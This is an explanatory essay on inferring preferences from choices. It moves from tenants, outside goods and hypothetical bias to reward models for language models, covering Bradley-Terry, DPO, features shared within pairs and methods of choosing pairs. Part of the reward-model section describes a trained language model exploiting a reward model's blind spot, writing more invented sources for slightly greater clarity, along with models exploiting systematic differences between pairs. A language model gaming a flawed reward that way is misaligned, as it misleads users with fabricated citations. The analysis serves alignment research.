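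Assumptions about the reward can also remove the ambiguity. In a standard model of company investment, a firm chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. With 400 states, the rank was 552, but identification required 799. Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and investment, which made the three weights exactly identifiable. The assumption works by ruling out an owner who enjoys productive years for their own sake. That seems harmless for a firm, but the same step applied to the walker would assume that she does not mind rain, when the observer wanted to find out whether she does.

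### The option of taking nothing

So far the tenant has had to rent a flat. Suppose she can instead sleep in a van with no windows, no rent and no running water. The van's features are (0, 0, 0), so the row for A minus the van is (3, 10, 1), and the weight on water no longer cancels.

| Weight on water | Takes A | Takes B | Takes neither | Share of A among flats taken | Fall in demand for A if its rent rises 1% |
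|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 99% | 69% | 2.98% |
| 0 | 41% | 18% | 41% | 69% | 1.78% |
| 5 | 69% | 31% | 0.5% | 69% | 0.94% |

A letting agent who records only signed leases sees 69 per cent in every row. The evidence about water comes from the number of people who sign nothing. The last column shows that this number also matters for the agent's business, because the agent cannot tell how many customers a higher rent would drive away without knowing how many are close to signing nothing.

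Economists who estimate demand often have this problem, because sales data do not record the people who looked but bought nothing. Economists call this choice the outside good. *Demand estimation without knowledge of outside good shares* (Bugni, Horowitz and Zhang, 2026) cites a survey of 29 articles in leading journals that used the most common demand model. Of these, 24 relied on ad hoc assumptions about the size of the market, which determine the outside good's share, and only five of the 29 checked whether their results depended on these assumptions.

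Bugni and colleagues work out what one can infer from the sales data without such assumptions. In the simplest model, everyone chooses by softmax with the same weights. The data then identify the weights on price and on other features that vary between products, but the constant common to all the products could be any number. When people differ in how much they mind high prices, even the average weight on price is only partially identifiable.

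A simulation of 50,000 markets, each with two products, illustrates this. The true constant was −4, and a 1 per cent price rise cut demand for one of the products by 1.74 per cent. An observer who knew only that at least 80 per cent of people bought nothing could place the constant between −5 and 0 and the fall in demand between 0.83 and 2.88 per cent. Knowing the share who bought nothing to within five percentage points narrowed these ranges to between −5 and −1 and between 1.38 and 2.53 per cent. A rough count of the people who bought nothing is therefore useful, but it still leaves a wide range of possible values.

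The outside option lets an observer infer the combined value of everything that the flats share and the van lacks, including water, a kitchen, a lock and an address, but not how much of that value comes from water. The result also depends on where people go when they don't rent a flat. If the tenant would otherwise stay with her parents, who have running water, every option has water again and its weight cancels as before.

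### Decisions with uncertain outcomes

Amin and Singh's second stage used gambles to measure how much better one state is than another. Everyday choices also involve gambles, and these can expose a preference about something that nobody chooses outright. Suppose every flat in a city has running water, but old pipes leave some buildings dry for 10 per cent of the year and others for 1 per cent. Flats in the two kinds of building differ by 0.09 in expected water, so the water column of M is no longer zero. The evidence is weak, because the information in a choice depends on the square of the difference. At the same choice probabilities, the observer needs about 120 times as many choices as with a flat that has no water at all.

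In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), Laidlaw and Russell study people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing the facts, such as a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may be ill. If every diagnosis is certain, the doctor can avoid both missed illnesses and needless treatments, so her choices don't show how she weighs one mistake against the other. But if she treats patients with a 20 per cent chance of illness and not those with a 10 per cent chance, an observer can infer that she considers a missed illness between four and nine times as bad as a needless treatment. Laidlaw and Russell prove that preferences of this kind are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain.

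As with the lead pipes, the observer needs to know what the chooser believes. If the doctor thinks that patients with a 10 per cent chance have only a 5 per cent chance, the observer will infer the wrong trade-off even if the doctor's choices are consistent.

### What people have left in place

The vase left intact in a busy room was evidence about the preferences of the people there. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah et al., 2019) shows how to calculate the strength of such evidence. The likelihood of a set of weights is the probability that people with those weights would have left the room in its present state, summed over all the histories that lead to that state.

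Suppose the direct way across a room knocks over a vase, and walking around it reduces the resident's utility by 1 unit. A softmax resident who does not care about the vase takes the detour 27 per cent of the time, so the vase has about a 2 in a million chance of surviving ten crossings. A resident who would lose 5 units if it broke takes the detour 98 per cent of the time, so the vase has an 83 per cent chance of surviving ten crossings.

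If the vase stands in a far corner, it survives whether or not the resident cares about it, so its condition is no evidence of what the resident wants. Shah and colleagues tested such a room in simulation. Their program learned nothing useful about the vase, and the robot broke it. The state of the world can reveal a preference only if people had a way to change that state and some reason to do so. The robot also has to know roughly how long people have lived in the room and what they could have done, because if the vase was delivered this morning, nobody may have crossed the room since it arrived.

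### Features that cannot be taken away

Researchers cannot change some features, such as gravity, and changing others would do unacceptable harm. It would be wrong, for example, to cut off a family's water to see what they would pay to get it back. Accidental cuts provide some evidence, but coping for two days with bottled water does not show how a household would manage for a year. Tenants may also reject a flat without water because they suspect the landlord is careless, and an observer would mistake their distrust for a desire for water.

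The observer can instead ask the tenant to imagine choosing between B and E. This adds the missing row to M without anyone building E. However, the tenant is then only saying what she would choose, and she loses nothing if her answer is wrong.

Economists have often compared hypothetical and real values for goods that people can buy. Murphy and colleagues, in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005), collected 83 comparisons from 28 studies. The median ratio of hypothetical to real value was 1.35, but some ratios were far higher. An earlier analysis of 29 studies, *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001), found that people overstated values by a factor of about three on average.

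Suppose the tenant's answers imply a weight of 5 on water, or about €1,670 a month. Dividing by 1.35 gives 3.7, which is above the threshold of 2, so B is still the better flat for her. Dividing by three gives 1.7, which is below the threshold, so the observer should pick E. Unless her answers are badly misleading, they rule out a strong dislike of water, but they do not determine which of these two flats is better for her.

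Hypothetical choices seem better at showing which features matter and their relative importance. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared survey answers with Swiss referendums in which residents had voted on individual applications for citizenship. A sample of Swiss citizens judged hypothetical applicants described in the same terms. When the survey showed two applicants side by side, the estimated effects of features such as country of origin were on average within two percentage points of their effects in the real votes.

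These comparisons require real choices, but an observer most needs hypothetical questions when there are no real choices to observe. People who have rented many flats can probably say quite accurately how much extra rent they would pay for more light. Someone who has never lived without running water has to guess what it would be like, and an observer cannot use her choices to check how accurate her guess is.

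## Shared features in the comparisons that train language models

Developers of language models also rely on people choosing between prepared options. A person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. From many thousands of these choices, the developer fits a reward model, a neural network that scores responses, and then trains the language model to write responses that score highly. Fitting the reward model is a form of IRL with two options in each set. Any property that both responses share cancels out of the comparison, but the language model may later write responses that lack it.

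### From pairs of responses to a reward

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂,

P(first preferred) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

This is the softmax choice probability for two options, with the numerator and denominator divided by exp(r(x, y₁)). Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the network scores one response 2 higher than the other, the predicted probability that a person prefers it is 88 per cent. The loss is 0.13 if the person chooses that response and 2.13 if they choose the other.

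In the second stage, the developer trains the language model for high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model it started as. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, give the best policy under this objective:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the reference model, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this cancellation to fit the language model to people's choices without a separate reward model. DPO still learns only from differences between the two responses, so it also lacks evidence about the value of features they share.

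### Terms that depend only on the prompt

If a reward model gives every response to a question about tax 50 extra points, both responses in a pair gain 50 and the training loss stays the same. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, prove that the loss is also unchanged by any other term c(x) that is constant across the responses to a prompt.

Adding c(x) to the reward usually does no harm in a chatbot, because the chatbot has to answer the prompt it receives and never chooses between prompts. The addition does not change which response scores highest. It does not change the trained policy either, because it multiplies both exp(r/β) and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β).

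The extra points do matter when a developer pools responses to many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones as training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on 1,512 responses to 378 prompts. People had rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. For each of six reward models, the researchers selected the 30 per cent of responses with the highest scores. These had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each score the model's average score for other responses to the same prompt. This didn't change the rankings within any prompt, but the responses selected using the new scores had average ratings 0.07 to 0.33 lower.

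Three of the six models had learned only from pairs, and they lost 0.15 to 0.33. Their training loss had not determined how their scores compared across prompts, yet those comparisons contained useful information. This is likely because the same network scores responses to every prompt, so what it learns about good responses to some prompts carries over to others.

For the prompt's contribution to cancel, it must also be added separately to the reward. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) doubt that it usually is. For example, brevity is worth more in a summary than in a short story. The type of task is the same for both responses, but it changes the value of brevity, just as the water supply changed the value of a bath.

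### When the trained model can vary what the pairs did not

A term that depends only on the prompt is the same for every possible response to that prompt. Other properties can be the same in the two responses people compared but differ in responses the language model writes later.

Suppose a reward depends on two features of a response, its clarity and the number of sources it invents. People value a point of clarity at 1 and an invented source at −3. The developer collects comparisons of responses from an earlier model that never cited anything, so none of the responses contains an invented source. If two responses have clarity 3 and 1, their rewards differ by 2 whatever the weight on invented sources. The column of the matrix M for invented sources contains only zeros, so that weight is not identifiable.

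The new model does sometimes cite sources. Suppose that for one prompt it can write either response C, with clarity 4 and one invented source, or response D, with clarity 3 and no invented sources. Before training on the reward, it writes C in 1 per cent of cases and D in the other 99 per cent. People would score C at 1 and D at 3. The table shows the results of the policy formula for three reward models that fit the comparisons equally well.

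| Learned weight on an invented source | Probability that people prefer the clearer response in the training pair | Share of C after training, β = 1 | Share of C after training, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (correct) | 0.88 | 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| 0 | 0.88 | 2.7% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.88 | 36% | above 99.9% |

Even a reward model that is indifferent to invented sources makes them common, because C is slightly clearer. The penalty for diverging from the reference model limits the damage when β is 1, but it also limits how much the model can improve. Testing the reward model on new pairs from the earlier model would not reveal the problem, because all three reward models would predict people's choices equally well.

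The same can happen when every response in the training pairs shares a property, such as politeness. The language model may then drop that property for a small gain in something else.

### What a neural network puts in the gap

Fitting a linear reward by gradient ascent leaves the weight on a shared feature at its starting value. A neural network usually has no separate weight for invented sources. It computes a score from thousands of internal quantities, and adjusting these to reward clarity also changes how it scores citations. If the clearer responses also tended to sound authoritative, the network may have learned to reward an authoritative tone, which invented sources add to. The score it gives invented sources depends on its architecture, its initial weights and whatever accompanied clarity in the pairs, not on anyone's judgement of those sources. A larger network or more labels of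 the same kind would not supply the missing evidence about that judgement, as Xing found for inattention and defaults in human labels.

Developers usually start a reward model from an existing language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied how much the choice of starting model matters. They had ten leading reward models score possible one-word answers to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Google's Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "love".

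The developers of these ten models had used different data, so the team also trained its own reward models. It trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion on the same set of about 77,000 preference pairs, with identical settings. The gap between them narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data reduced the gap, and closing most of it seemed to require roughly 100,000 pairs. But a third reward model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

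These results show that the starting model influences what a reward model values. The pairs probably still contained some evidence about achievement and relationships, because the gap between the two models narrowed as they learned from the same pairs. If a property had been exactly equal within every pair, the pairs could have changed its score only through other properties, and the two models would not necessarily have moved closer together.

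### Experiments that change what differs within pairs

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured how training on preference pairs changes the opinions a language model expresses. They asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration, and used GPT-4o to estimate the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. In two widely used datasets, the preferred and rejected responses in most pairs differed in style, tone or length, but they rarely differed much in stance.

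The researchers describe the effect of these ordinary pairs as minimal, but it varied by topic and training method. On abortion, immigration and climate change, training on one of the datasets raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.01 to 0.27. They then built 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. When they labelled the supportive response as preferred, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53, compared with 0.02 for ordinary pairs. When they labelled the opposing response as preferred, DPO moved the model only partway towards opposition.

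The contrast in stance did not have this effect with every method. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, raised support on immigration by 0.15 with the new pairs and 0.18 with the ordinary ones. PPO, which trains against a separate reward model, raised it by 0.00 with the new pairs and 0.11 with the ordinary ones. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the PPO result to the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and found larger changes when they weakened it. The new pairs also concentrated on controversial topics, so they differed from the ordinary ones in more than stance. A difference within pairs provides evidence about a preference, but the training method affects how far the language model acts on it.

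Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ran a more controlled test of reward models. They took responses already scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and generated preferences from a reward that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. They trained the reward model on the text and the preferences, but not the scores. They varied how strongly the two scores correlated in the training data, then tested the model on new responses whose scores had either the same correlation or a negative one.

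| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. As the correlation rises, accuracy falls by less than two points on the ordinary test but by nearly seven on responses that break the correlation, so the ordinary test barely reveals the problem. The third row is realistic, because the correlation in the full dataset was 0.63. This is a milder version of the problem with view and stairs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that unlimited data would still separate the two properties, because the correlation was never perfect.

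A second experiment used simulated labellers, some of whom judged responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. In the most extreme training set, the first group saw only ordinary requests and the second saw only prompts meant to provoke harmful behaviour. All three reward models trained on this set scored just under 55 per cent when predicting how either group would judge the other group's prompts. Accuracy rose when the training data included some examples of labellers judging the other group's prompts.

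Pairs can also differ in too many ways at once. Some developers save on labelling by having one model write every preferred response and another write every rejected one. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares this method with having a separate judge label pairs of responses from many models. The share of pairs that the trained model ranked correctly differed by about 27 per cent between the two methods. The paper takes this as a sign that responses from the single pair of models differed systematically in ways other than quality, which the trained model could exploit.

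*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), a study outside language models, tried adding the missing comparisons. People compared short segments of an agent's behaviour, and the researchers' model assumed that they preferred the segment with the higher total reward. Under this assumption, a constant reward per step cancels when both segments have the same number of steps, so comparing them cannot reveal the constant. The learned rewards often led to poor behaviour. The researchers added 50 pairs that could help resolve this ambiguity, and concluded that the lack of such pairs was at least part of the cause of the poor behaviour.

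None of these experiments directly tests the case of the invented sources. A direct test would train one neural reward model on pairs in which the two responses always match in some property, train another on pairs in which that property varies, and compare how the two models score responses that differ in it. The algebra shows that the matched pairs contain no evidence about the property if its effect is separate and additive, but it does not show how large or harmful the resulting errors usually are. Earlier work, mostly from 2023 and 2024, documented reward models that favoured long or heavily formatted answers, but those properties varied within pairs.

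### Choosing which pairs to label

Writing an extra response costs a language model very little, while paying a person to compare two responses is expensive. Han and colleagues therefore propose to generate many responses to each prompt and have people label only the most informative pairs. They give two conditions under which the trained policy approaches the best one as the number of labels grows:

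1. Diversity: for every prompt, and for every direction in which the weights could be wrong, at least two of the generated responses differ by some minimum amount in that direction.
2. Coverage: the pairs that people label include enough of these differences in every such direction.

With a linear reward, each pair has a feature difference d, which is one row of M. Let Σ be the average of ddᵀ over the labelled pairs, and let the matrix I measure how strongly the policy depends on each direction. Han and colleagues prove that after n labels the policy's shortfall is at most a constant times tr(IΣ⁺)/n, where Σ⁺ is the inverse of Σ in the directions that vary. They also prove that no method's average shortfall can be lower than a smaller constant times the same quantity. If clarity and invented sources vary independently, the part of this quantity due to invented sources is inversely proportional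 to the share of pairs that differ in them. Raising that share from 1 in 100 to 1 in 4 makes that part 25 times smaller.

In a simulation with 16 responses to each of 200 prompts, this method cut the shortfall by 4 to 44 per cent compared with one earlier selection method and by 58 to 61 per cent compared with another. In a test on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, GPT-4.1 picked the model's answers more often when it was trained on half of 160,800 existing pairs selected this way than when it was trained on an arbitrary half.

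The guarantee does not cover a property that is the same in all the generated responses. Han and colleagues define the directions that matter as those in which some candidate pair differs, and assume that the weights are already correct in every other direction. In the example, this would mean assuming that the reward model starts with a weight of −3 on invented sources. Better selection helps when informative pairs are rare, but if there are none, the developer has to create them, for instance by using a different model or editing responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend varying such properties deliberately, which requires the developer to think of them first.

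### Comparing responses to different prompts

Comparisons between responses can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each response and a line between any two that people have compared. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that if the graph is connected, the comparisons determine every score once a convention fixes the overall level. If people compare only responses to the same prompt, 1,000 prompts produce at least 1,000 separate pieces, and adding a constant to every score in one piece doesn't change the predicted choices. If each prompt's responses are connected, 999 well-placed comparisons between prompts would join the pieces, given enough labels for each.

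*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) tested comparisons between responses to different prompts, using a strong reward model in place of human judges. These comparisons produced better reward models than comparisons between responses to the same prompt. They helped most when the responses to each prompt were very similar, in which case comparisons within a prompt often failed to produce a useful reward model. Responses to different prompts share fewer properties, so comparing them can provide evidence about more properties.

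*Reviving The Classics* (2025) points out that the method assumes a person judges answers to all prompts on a single scale. A judge would have to decide, for example, whether a poem answers one request better than a tax calculation answers another. People may find that much harder than comparing two poems, but the simulated judge did not.

### Judging one response at a time

A person can also judge a response on its own, for example by saying whether it is acceptable. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use such judgements to fix the scale of a reward model that represents disagreement between people. They assume that the utility of a response varies from person to person, following a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

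P(first preferred) = Φ[(r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)]

As with softmax, the comparisons do not determine the reward's zero point or overall scale. If every comparison is between responses to the same prompt, both can differ from prompt to prompt.

Fang and colleagues add two thresholds, or anchors, such as "acceptable" at τ₁ = 0 and "good" at τ₂ = 1. For each threshold, let q be the share of people who place the response above it, and let z = Φ⁻¹(q). Then z₁ = (r − τ₁)/s and z₂ = (r − τ₂)/s, which gives

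s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁

Suppose 84 per cent of people find a response acceptable and 50 per cent find it good. Then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean r and the standard deviation s are both 1. With the first threshold alone, we could infer only that r equals s, which would also be true if both were 2. Each response has two unknowns, r and s, so two thresholds are enough to find them.

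This requires normally distributed utilities, thresholds that mean the same thing for every prompt, and correct labels. Existing datasets rarely contain such judgements, so Fang and colleagues obtained them by applying cut-offs to scores from another reward model or from AI or human judges. Any mistake those judges make about invented sources would carry over to the new reward model.

Rating each response on its own can reveal some preferences that comparisons miss. Suppose both responses to some prompts invent sources, and neither response to the other prompts does. Comparing the two responses to each prompt then gives no evidence about whether raters dislike invented sources. Lower ratings for the responses that invent sources would be evidence that they do, provided the prompts are otherwise similar. If no rated response invents a source, ratings don't help either.

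Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether absolute ratings improve selection across prompts. They trained three versions of a reward model on four rated responses to each of 5,239 prompts. The first learned the correct average rating for each prompt, the second learned averages shuffled between prompts, and the third learned only the differences within prompts. With 1.7 billion parameters, the first version selected responses rated 0.11 points higher than the second's and 0.12 points higher than the third's. The third was slightly more accurate than the first at ranking responses to the same prompt (76.1 per cent against 75.3 per cent), so anyone choosing between them by the usual accuracy test would have picked the one that was worse at selection across prompts.

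*WildReward* (2026) obtains absolute labels from signs of satisfaction in users' conversations and reports scores that are more consistent across prompts than those of conventional reward models. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested its reward model on their 378 prompts, the responses it selected had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the averages for the six other models. Its advantage may therefore depend on the kind of quality the developer wants to measure.

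### How strongly people prefer a response

A single choice shows which response someone prefers but not by how much. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) infers some of this from response time, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. The method sorts comparisons by response time within groups where times are comparable, such as those from one person. It then fits a reward so that, within each group, faster choices have larger reward differences between the two responses. In simulations, it matched the Bradley-Terry model's performance with 61 to 83 per cent of the data.

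Strength is still a difference between two rewards. Suppose the responses to one prompt are worth 3 and 1, and those to another are worth 10 and 9, so the strengths are 2 and 1. If the second pair were worth 2 and 1 instead, the strengths would be the same, but the best response would belong to the first prompt. Ranking strengths across prompts can show that the first gap is larger, but not which prompt has the better responses. For the same reason, strength gives no evidence about a property that both responses share.

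People may also judge some prompts more consistently than others. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) allows for this by dividing the difference in reward by a noise scale q for each prompt. Choices again reveal only this ratio. To separate the difference in reward from q, the paper uses margins m, amounts in units of reward that represent the strength of each preference. The score for each comparison is (difference in reward − m)/q.

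Suppose someone prefers response A to B, B to C, and A to C. Adding the first two scores and subtracting the third cancels all the rewards and leaves −(m_AB + m_BC − m_AC)/q. If the margins are 1, 1 and 2, this is zero for every q, so it gives no information about q. If they are 1, 1 and 1, it is −1/q, which determines q. Khorasani and colleagues prove that known margins identify the scale exactly when it is impossible to assign each response a fixed number so that every margin is the difference between its two responses' numbers.

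A single comparison can always be written that way, and most prompts in the training data had only one distinct pair of responses. Even with several pairs, the scores that the proof assumes are known cannot be read directly from people's labels. The researchers therefore fitted one network to estimate each prompt's noise scale from its features, which assumes that similar prompts have similar noise scales.
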